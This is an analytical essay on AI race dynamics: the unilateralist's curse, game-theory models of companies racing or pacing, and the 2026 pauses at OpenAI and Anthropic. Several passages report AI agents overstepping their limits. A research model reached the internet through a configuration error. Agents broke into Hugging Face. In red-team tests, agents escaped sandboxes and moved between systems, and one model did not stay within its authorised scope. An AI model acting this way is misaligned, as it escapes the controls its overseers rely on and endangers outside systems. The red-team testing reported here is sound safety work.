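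Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants each AI company to make such decisions for itself. In September 2026 he said that it was up to each company to ensure that its technology is safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He expects market forces and competition to push companies towards safety, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. Pachocki, at OpenAI, had already written that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If each company decides for itself, OpenAI can slow down because of Pachocki's doubts, but Meta does not have to.

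In November Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, warned against letting control of society pass to AI. Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026) reports that he also defended the company's record, including a delay of several months to its Muse model.

### One approval, a majority or a veto

Bostrom and colleagues treat each party's estimate as the true value of the step plus a random error. When the true value is negative, a party wrongly approves if its error is large enough to make the step look good. If this happens with probability p, and N parties make their errors independently, the probability that at least one of them approves is

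1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose that a step is harmful and that each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that at least one of them takes the step is 41%, and with ten developers it rises to 65%. If the five instead held a majority vote and kept to the result, at least three would have to be wrong for the step to go ahead, and the chance of that is about 0.9%.

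A veto produces the opposite error. If any of the five developers can block a beneficial step, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, they will block it in 41% of cases.

| Rule among five parties | A harmful step goes ahead | A beneficial step fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can approve | 41% | 0.001% |
| The majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one can veto | 0.001% | 41% |

If a pause works only when every developer joins, any one of them can block it, so a beneficial pause would fail just as often.

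A majority vote makes the fewest errors overall, but the two kinds of error may not be equally bad. If harmful and beneficial steps are equally common, giving everyone a veto works better than a majority vote only when a harmful step does at least 47 times as much harm as a beneficial one does good. Few business decisions come near that ratio, but a step with a serious chance of causing extinction could exceed it.

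The curse also gets worse when the danger is hard to estimate. In the version of the model with normally distributed errors, if a typical error is as large as the harm itself, one developer wrongly approves in 16% of cases, and at least one of five does so in 58%. If the typical error is twice as large, these figures rise to 31% and 84%. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that rare disasters fit the second case because assessors have little data, so they rely on their own models and reach very different conclusions. He thinks that institutions already keep the curse under control in most of life, and that it matters most for small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. He wrote that future AI fell into all three categories.

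### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which someone who acts for the common good should become less willing to take or block a step alone, just enough to cancel the group's tendency to err.

The parties can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. OpenAI says it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and incident reports. But sharing evidence can be dangerous, for example when a test reveals how to carry out an attack. People who have seen the same evidence may also still disagree.

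A developer that cannot consult the others can still correct its own judgement. Its choice matters only if all the others hold back, so it should ask how good the step is likely to be in that case. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the mathematics. Suppose a step is as likely to be beneficial as harmful, and each of five developers judges correctly 90% of the time. If one approves and the other four do not, the step has a one in 730 chance of being beneficial.

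This reasoning stops working if everybody follows it. When all five developers hold back whatever they think, their inaction is no longer evidence against the step, and each again has a reason to trust its own judgement. The stable solution in this example is for each developer to act on its own approval only about half the time. A harmful step then goes ahead in 23% of cases instead of 41%, and a beneficial one fails to go ahead in 5%. A majority vote is still far better on both counts. According to evidence mentioned in the post, firms bidding in federal auctions make a similar correction impressively well. However, those firms can bid more carefully after overpaying, and developers would have no such chance to adjust after causing an extinction.

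The parties can also defer to somebody else's decision without changing their minds, which Bostrom and colleagues describe as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the curse, because that person is as likely to be too cautious as too bold. But the group would depend on that person's judgement, and hardly anyone would accept the rule. More realistically, the parties can follow existing laws and customs or hold a majority vote. If they can't hold a vote, each can choose to act only if it expects most of the others would approve.

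American microbiologists showed a form of deference in 1974 by agreeing to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for continuing. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Pachocki made a similar proposal in November 2026, under which developers would commit not to cross shared limits until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a definite milestone. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect.

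### Shared mistakes and shared interests

Five AI companies would not judge risk independently, because they train their models in similar ways, read the same research and hire one another's staff. The signatures under *Pacing the Frontier* show that worries spread across rival companies, and false confidence can spread in the same way. One company's release can also directly affect how another assesses its own model. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) that some companies had started to assess how much risk their models add to the risk from competitors' models. If one developer wrongly releases a dangerous model, the next dangerous model will then seem to add little risk.

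Suppose each of the five still errs 10% of the time, but half of those errors come from a mistake they all share. At least one of them then takes the harmful step in 28% of cases, down from 41% when errors are independent, because the errors more often coincide. But a majority now approves the step in 5% of cases instead of 0.9%. Shared mistakes therefore reduce the curse but also make majority voting, the best remedy for it, less reliable. Adding an assessor with different evidence and training would improve the vote more than adding a sixth company. A commenter on another forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, imagines a population in which 90% of people take their opinion from one guru. A step the guru favours appears to have a huge majority behind it, although only one person has judged it.

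Profit is a bigger problem for Bostrom and colleagues' model, because they assume that everyone wants the common good. According to a commentary posted by Willison (2026), a company earns back much of an AI model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. Suppose that commercial pressure, including the fear of being overtaken, raises each company's chance of wrongly approving a step from 10% to 60%. At least one of the five then wrongly approves in 99% of cases, and a majority does in 68%. A majority vote is therefore worse than letting one of the companies decide, because it magnifies whichever way the members lean. Sharing evidence wouldn't help much either, because the companies don't disagree with the public about the facts.

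Other disagreements are about values, like the one between old and young people over how long to wait for cures. In these cases, the step has no single true value for one side to overestimate. A vote can still settle what to do, but it shows what most people prefer, and the minority may not have made a mistake.

### Steps that cannot be undone

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it. The commentary *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* reports that Anthropic pulled the release of its Fable model in 2026 in response to the US government, and that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers at the government's request. The unilateralist's curse is milder when a release can be reversed. Bostrom and colleagues point out that it still applies, because harm may occur before anyone notices, and parties who disagree can waste effort doing and undoing the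 same thing.

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall the copies. If any developer may publish, one developer's mistaken decision to do so is permanent. Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that a law cannot both let anyone post any open model they like and deal with catastrophic risks. Even a product that a company could legally withdraw may be too popular for a government to ban, which is why Armstrong thinks large technology companies should worry about the unilateralist's curse more than small ones.

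Armstrong also observes that an early step matters less when reliable checks follow. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials will look for them. In the example with five developers, one later check that stops nine harmful steps in ten would cut the 41% to about 4%. A company can therefore start a training run on its own judgement more safely if someone independent examines the model before the company uses it to build a successor. Without that examination, the decision to train the model may in effect also settle whether the company uses it that way.

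### Who should have a vote

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* rejects conformity as a general rule because people who defied their contemporaries have often done great good. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. The post argues that punishment, loyalty and habit already discourage people from acting alone, and that a further rule would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether conformity would have improved history, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse helped by offsetting this.

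Neither side can settle this by counting examples of heroic individuals, because the cases differ in what one person could cause. Semmelweis's colleagues could test his advice and drop it if it failed. Another of the post's examples, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, declined to treat a false missile alarm as real. His case supports letting one person stop an irreversible step, which is different from letting one person take it.

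The result of a vote depends on who votes. People who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build mostly don't found companies to build it, so a vote among developers leaves out many of the most cautious people. Bostrom and colleagues describe the same skew in general terms, and add that it may be wrong to leave out people the step will affect. They also see a case for excluding a party that wants to vote but would ignore the result. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas warned that conformity can strengthen groups that are already powerful, and gave the example of a criminal cartel that society would prefer to see fall apart. AI companies that get used to agreeing on safety might also start fixing prices.

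A government can bring in some of the missing voters and overrule the most optimistic company under its laws. But if five governments decide independently for their own companies, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful step, the step again goes ahead somewhere in 41% of cases. Better national decisions would reduce this risk but not remove it. If each government followed the majority of five independent assessors, each with the same 10% error rate, the figure would fall to about 4%.

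An international body could decide once for everyone. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* favours an organisation that could coordinate action across the world, including slowing frontier development when needed. Its voting rule would matter as much as its membership. In the United Nations Security Council, any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, and a member that gains from the status quo loses little by vetoing a change. Repeated votes can correct honest mistakes. If the five judge a beneficial proposal afresh each year, they block it three years running in only 7% of cases. But repeating the vote does not help when a member vetoes the proposal out of an interest that stays the same.

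The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when the members disagree. If research stops unless all five members approve it, a harmful step almost never goes ahead, but the members block a beneficial one in 41% of cases. If research continues unless all five agree to stop it, a harmful step goes ahead in 41% of cases, the same rate as when any of five developers could act alone.

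## Why competing companies may go faster than they think safe

Rivalry can push companies past the speed they all consider safe, even when they agree exactly on how dangerous that speed is. This problem is separate from disagreement about the danger, which companies can address by sharing their evidence or taking a vote. Economists study rivalry with small mathematical models of a race, in which each party does the best it can for itself given what the others do. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no party can gain by changing only its own. The parties can easily end up in an equilibrium that none of them likes.

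### Winning by cutting precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

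Suppose first that the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, not even their own. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

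s × e / μ = 1 / n, or s = μ / (e × n).

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race to build the first AI in which a team that skimps on safety is more likely to win, but its win is more likely to end in disaster. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level equal to μ divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity, or takes full precautions if the result is more than 1. Here μ is the importance of capability relative to safety in deciding who wins, and full enmity means that a team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If both had taken full precautions, each would still have won half the time, and its expected payoff would have been twice as high.

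The formula also shows why more teams and more enmity increase the danger. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it loses less by making its own victory more dangerous. Enmity raises the value of beating the others. A high μ reduces the danger, because cutting corners then does little to help a team catch up with a more skilled one.

Armstrong and colleagues then give the teams more information. In one version each team knows its own capability, and in another it knows every team's. The table shows the results of their formulas for μ = 2.

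| Chance of disaster | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Each team knows its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team knows all of them | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In every column, the danger grows at least slightly as the teams learn more. When all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the best team and the second matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety below s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e) × s. The leader therefore lowers its safety to Δ/e, the highest level at which the second team has no reason to overtake. With full enmity (e = 1), a leader that knows it is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70% of the time.

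When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. But if two strong teams know they are equally capable, both will cut corners on safety. Knowing rivals' capabilities can therefore increase the risk, which Armstrong and colleagues call a "curse of too much information".

The curse has exceptions. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, disaster follows in 78% of races if each team knows only its own capability, and in 67% if everything is public. Adding teams can also reduce the risk. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, a weak team that took big risks is less likely to win against a larger field. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, disaster follows in 3% of races between two teams and about 1% of races among five.

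The safest case, in which teams do not know even their own capability, is of little use as policy because no rule can stop a company from knowing how good its models are. The realistic choice is between private and public knowledge, and the differences between those two in the table are much smaller.

### Races that luck can decide

In this model the slightest advantage wins the whole race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace that certainty with odds. They consider two states that compete for a dangerous military technology, with the same trade between safety and performance. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

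e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂)),

where e is the base of natural logarithms and no longer enmity. The number m measures how decisive a lead is. With m at 1, a state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time, and with m at 10 it wins 88% of the time. As m grows without limit, the better state always wins, as in *Racing to the Precipice*.

Races are usually more dangerous when they are decisive, meaning that the outcome depends less on luck, because a state then gains more by cutting corners. When capabilities are public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut their precautions drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is stronger only in highly decisive races. In races that depend more on luck, public knowledge of capabilities makes a disaster less likely than private knowledge does.

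They expect m to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, because the developers then know fairly well how resources turn into progress. AI in 2026 seems to fit that description, since companies build each model largely by improving on the last. On the other hand, several companies can make money from models of similar quality, so a company with a small lead does not take all the profit. The sign of the effect depends on m, which nobody has measured for this race.

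Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more everyone's safety depends on the loser's precautions, the more dangerous the race becomes. Each state bears the whole burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival, so both take less care. AI companies are in a similar position, because a model that comes second can still escape control.

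The race for the first atomic bomb shows how much a mistaken belief about a rival can matter. Edward Teller, a physicist on the American project, feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues think development came before safety partly because the government didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

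### Racing for a prize with negative value

A company can even race to build something it would prefer nobody to build. Suppose that general AI is worth 10 to the company that builds it if all goes well, but that there is a 20% chance of a disaster in which every company loses 100. The builder's expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, whereas each company would get 0 if nobody built it. A company that stays out while a rival builds it faces the same risk with no chance of the gain, so its expected value is −0.2 × 100 = −20. If a company is sure that somebody will build the system, it joins the race because −12 is better than −20.

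In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a critical market size, firms still race to reach general AI even though the expected payoff to a firm from reaching it is negative. Below that size, the expected payoff is positive.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, a larger part goes into speed, and the resulting system is more dangerous. Giving each firm more resources always brings general AI sooner, but it can make the result more or less dangerous, depending on whether the market is above or below a critical size. A limit on computing power could therefore make the outcome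 safer in one market and more dangerous in another, even though it slows research in both. The researchers find that mergers, rules on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances.

### Two companies and a moving safety line

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once and cannot react to one another. Company leaders, however, tend to say that their choice depends on what their competitors do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so". Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether companies can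 restrain one another without such an agreement.

Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so one unit is a year's work at full speed. A safety threshold, which stands for alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits, no matter which firm went too far.

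Each firm earns a profit of e^(αA − βB) a year, where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Progress raises a firm's own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow if they advance together. Development is free, so the risk of disaster is a firm's only reason to slow down.

Suppose that the danger above the threshold is constant, at a rate of λ a year, and that both firms start exactly on the threshold. They could keep pace with it for ever, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Profits then grow at g(α − β) a year. With a discount rate of r, and measured in years of current profit, each firm is worth

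1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If both race instead, profits grow at α − β, but the danger works like extra discounting, and each firm is worth

1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth that both firms give up by slowing down. If α − β is 0.3 and safety advances at half the speed of racing firms, pacing is worthwhile once the danger reaches 15% a year. If safety advances at 0.8 of their speed, 6% is enough, because pacing then gives up less growth.

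That inequality compares two choices the firms make together, but a firm that breaks away acts alone. The table gives the value of one firm, in years of current profit, if neither firm ever reacts to the other and α = 0.5, β = 0.2, g = 0.5, r = 0.4 and λ = 0.2.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Firm races | 5.0 | 3.3 |

Each firm gains by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 3.3 instead of the 4.0 they would get if both paced themselves. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the inequality alone would not get them out of it. They can get out because each firm can see the other's capability at every moment and respond at once. A firm that starts to sprint then never gets the 5.0 for racing alone, because its rival sprints too and both end up with 3.3. Under these conditions the inequality is enough to make pacing an equilibrium.

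But it doesn't guarantee that the firms will pace, because racing can also remain an equilibrium if each expects the other to race whatever happens. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the danger, λ, exceeds a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh argue for this cutoff by considering a firm that is slightly ahead and on the threshold, while its rival races to catch up. Until the rival reaches the threshold, the leader alone determines whether anyone is in danger. If it slows to the speed of safety, it avoids λ but gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. Above the cutoff, it gains from even a brief slowdown, so racing in every situation is no longer its best plan.

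The two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.2, they are:

| Danger above the threshold, g = 0.5 | Danger above the threshold, g = 0.8 | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15% a year | Below 6% a year | Only racing |
| 15% to 25% a year | 6% to 10% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above 25% a year | Above 10% a year | Only pacing |

In the top row, with 10% a year and g at 0.5, racing is worth 5 years of profit to each firm and pacing only 4. The firms have no coordination problem, because they would not want an agreement to pace even if a court could enforce it. If they race for ten years, the chance of disaster is 63%. If the disaster is extinction, nearly all of the loss falls on people outside the firms. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also considered the harm to society. In this case, only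 outsiders can slow the race, by making the firms pay for the danger or by limiting their speed.

In the middle row both firms prefer pacing, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Both hold back under the threat that if either breaks away, both will race for good, which makes a disaster certain eventually. The threat is believable because racing is each firm's best reply to a rival that races. A public commitment or a trusted go-between can help here, even without power to punish, if it convinces each firm that the other will hold back. A slowdown by one firm doesn't work if the rival keeps racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down alone loses about 1.5% of its value compared with racing at once.

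Even where pacing is an equilibrium, it may come too late. If the firms are level but already above the threshold, they must pause until safety catches up, and during the wait they forgo growth while the danger continues. In the example with a danger of 20% a year, the wait is worthwhile only if it is shorter than about seven months. If it would be longer, the firms race on. At 30% a year they would wait up to fifteen months. So two firms that could restrain themselves this year may be unable to next year, even if their estimate of the danger stays the same.

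When one firm leads, pacing requires it to let its rival catch up first. A leader far enough above the threshold prefers to keep racing and stay ahead, despite the risk.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, so it makes the technology safer and also reduces what firms give up by holding back. But if the danger grows steadily from zero as firms move above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, because a race then takes them above the threshold only slowly. Patient firms are more inclined to pace in this version, since they care more about the high risks that a long race brings later.

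Even firms that cooperate do not always choose safety. Fudenberg and Koh show that under some conditions, when the danger lies between the two cutoffs, taking turns at risky development can leave both firms better off than pacing does.

### Sprinting in secret

AI companies cannot see the models that their rivals use only internally. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag of L years before a firm can see its rival's new capability. A firm that starts to sprint gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before the rival notices. The rival then sprints too, but both firms have the same top speed, so it never catches up. The longer the lag, the larger the lead and the more a firm gains by sprinting in secret.

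The longest lag the firms can tolerate depends on the danger. With the same numbers as before and g at 0.5, pacing is not an equilibrium if the danger is below 15% a year, however short the lag. Pacing survives a lag of up to five months at 16%, and up to two and a half years at 20%. Above 25%, it survives any lag, because a firm gains nothing by sprinting even if its rival never responds. Secrecy therefore does the most harm where the firms only just prefer pacing. Any lag also leaves joint racing possible at every level of danger, even where full visibility would have ruled it out.

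Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through an embedded evaluator. To reassure competitors as well as the public, evaluators would have to tell rivals quickly how capable the internal models are. A company may find such disclosure much harder to accept than an inspection whose results are summarized for the public.

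In this part of the model, danger comes only from AI systems that a firm has already deployed, so a secret sprint is harmless until release. This assumption does not fit the events of 2026, when agents that were still in testing broke into Hugging Face. If undeployed systems are dangerous too, a secret sprint puts the firm at risk before it earns anything from the sprint, which makes sprinting less attractive. It also exposes everyone else to a danger they can't see.

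### When seeing more helps and when it hurts

Whether knowing more about rivals encourages caution depends on what firms learn and whether they can respond to it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how capable their rivals are, then choose their precautions once, with no chance to respond to each other's choices. Learning that a rival is close can only make cutting corners more tempting, which is the curse of too much information. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, visibility sustains restraint because firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond, so each can hold back on condition that the other does.

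The models also differ in what competitors can win. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams compete for a single victory that ends the race, so there is no later period in which to punish anyone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits for as long as no disaster happens, so each has something to lose from a future race. If companies came to believe, perhaps because of an intelligence explosion, that the next AI system would settle the contest for good, their situation would resemble Armstrong and colleagues' model, and the threat of racing later would no longer deter them.

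In practice, a single disclosure often provides both kinds of knowledge. A competitor can see from a company's published perplexity curve whether that company is speeding up and how far ahead it is. A company can partly separate the two, for example by having an evaluator confirm that it is keeping to an agreed limit without publishing its exact position. Armstrong and colleagues themselves observe that secrecy makes agreements harder because it hinders trust.

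A race can be more dangerous when companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, models two firms that can stop for good but cannot slow down or resume. If each sees at once when the other stops, the race always ends no later than the point at which a firm would prefer to stop even if its rival's technology froze that instant. Neither is afraid to stop first, because the other will see it and follow. If firms find out too slowly, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium, because the firm that stops first loses ground for a long time while the danger continues.

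They then add the possibility that the rival never stops, whatever happens. The authors call such a firm irrational, but one that sincerely sees no danger would behave the same way, so this version includes some of the disagreement behind the unilateralist's curse. If each firm thinks the other is unlikely enough to be willing to stop, both race until disaster. If each thinks the other is very likely to be willing, they almost certainly stop. At probabilities in between, they may do either.

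Detecting a rival's stop faster can then do harm before it does good. In one worked example, racing brings disaster at a rate of one per period, and each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would stop. If news of a stop takes more than 2.3 periods on average to arrive, the two can still stop together at an agreed time, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would be too dangerous. If the news takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, each firm prefers to keep going until it has that proof, so neither stops. Stopping first, in the hope that the other will soon follow, is worthwhile only if the news takes less than 0.6 periods. The exact numbers mean little outside the example, but monthly reports could conceivably work worse than either no reports or daily ones. If the firms trust each other more, the harmful middle range disappears.

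### What the models assume

In all these models, every party has the same understanding of the danger. The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* know where the safety threshold is, how fast it rises and how likely a disaster is above it. Real companies know none of these things, and they disagree about them. If one company believes the danger is 5% a year and another believes it is 30%, the first sees no reason to slow down and the second can't tell whether its rival is careless or merely optimistic.

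The firms are also alike in most of the models, and the two models by Fudenberg and Koh have only two firms. With more companies, each would have to watch all the others, and a single company that kept racing, including a newcomer, would remove the benefit of restraint for the rest. *Racing to Ruin* sketches how the result with perfect visibility extends to many firms, since each firm that stops can count on the remaining ones to stop in turn. This requires every firm to see every stop, and no firm to be the kind that never stops.

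Another weak point of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is its treatment of safety research, which raises the threshold at the same speed whatever the firms do. If Amodei is right that researchers need advanced systems to study, progress on safety might slow when companies pause. But companies also do much of the safety research, so a slowdown could free staff and computation for it and make the threshold rise faster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let firms choose how much to spend on safety, but in their model the choice is part of a race to a single goal.

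The sums in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* are finite only if firms discount the future at a higher rate than α − β, the rate at which profits grow if both race. In the example, that means more than 30% a year, which is very high for a large company. The discount rate does not affect the two cutoffs when the danger is constant, but it does affect how long a pause firms would accept.

Several of these assumptions also hold for countries. A disaster caused by one country would also hit its rival, each country has reason to fear falling behind, and neither can easily see what the other is building. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may apply to competition between the United States and China, and Emery-Xu and colleagues designed their model for states. Countries also fit the models because they have no government above them that could enforce a promise. Companies can escape that situation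 if they share a government that is willing to act.

The models' payoffs apply less well to countries. A government has far more to lose in an extinction than a company does, so it should prefer pacing at a much lower level of danger. But it may also lose more by coming second, since a country that falls behind may fear for its independence and not just the loss of customers. This corresponds to a higher enmity. The two differences have opposite effects on the willingness to pace, and none of the models quantifies either.

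Enmity also affects how a country behaves when it is behind. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study when states use a technology before they have learned to make it safe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if the weaker one is not very capable, the weaker state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. In those cases, a clear lead gives both sides time. But when enmity is high, a larger gap raises the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of that work.

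## What companies have done to slow themselves down

In models of an AI race, a company that holds back alone usually loses ground to the others. OpenAI and Anthropic still held back several times in 2026, without any agreement that others would do the same. These steps lasted from eleven days to about four months, and most of what the public knows about them comes from the two companies.

### The case for leaving it to companies

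A company sees what its models can do before anyone else, and it can act within days. When an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet in September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models without waiting for a regulator to learn of the problem. But a company may not understand what it sees. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?* that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, but didn't understand what it meant until an audit in July.

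Amodei adds that a careful company can lead its rivals to be more careful too, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". One way is through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. OpenAI's quick promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators fits this account, though Altman may have had other reasons to make it.

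Amodei admits that the strategy has a tension, because the leading company can influence the others most but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off, because he finds even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate and because Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) uses rough numbers to defend staying in the race. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if a careful company builds it first, and a 60% chance if a rival does. If the careful company quits, the chance is 60%. If it stays and has an even chance of finishing first, the chance is 70%. But if its presence speeds up everyone enough to lower both the 80% and the 60% by ten points, staying also gives 60% and so achieves nothing. Any company can also make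 this argument, since each can believe that it is the careful one.

In June 2026 OpenAI wrote that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A day later Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, and promised to help build the systems for doing so.

### Pauses, delays and a dropped pledge

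Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself, once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy describes what the whole industry would have to do to keep AI safe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic does not commit to doing all of this alone, and that anything less is presumably not enough. He concludes that nothing in the policy is a binding commitment.

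Anthropic still delayed its own training later that year, so a company can show restraint without having promised it. The weakness of the arrangement is that nobody could have held Anthropic to it. The main steps that the two companies took in 2026 were these:

| Company | What it held back | How long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos, a model that finds security holes in software | About four months, February to June | Too dangerous for the public |
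| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks in August | Stronger controls after the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | A model had reached the internet |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Security and alignment |
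| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capability research | 14 days per model | To slow recursive self-improvement |

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, it learns from rewards for completing tasks.

Holding back a release protects the public only if the company can control who uses the model. Anthropic announced Mythos in April and limited it to about forty companies, but an unauthorised group got in the same day through a contractor's access, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Amodei wrote in October that delaying the release had probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months.

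OpenAI's August pause affected only part of its training, but its largest planned training run also stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. The September pause was broader and has also ended. During that pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. Even a short pause can therefore reveal serious problems. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gives no figure.

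The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, delayed OpenAI's customers more than its research. GPT-6.2 Astra was available by mid-November.

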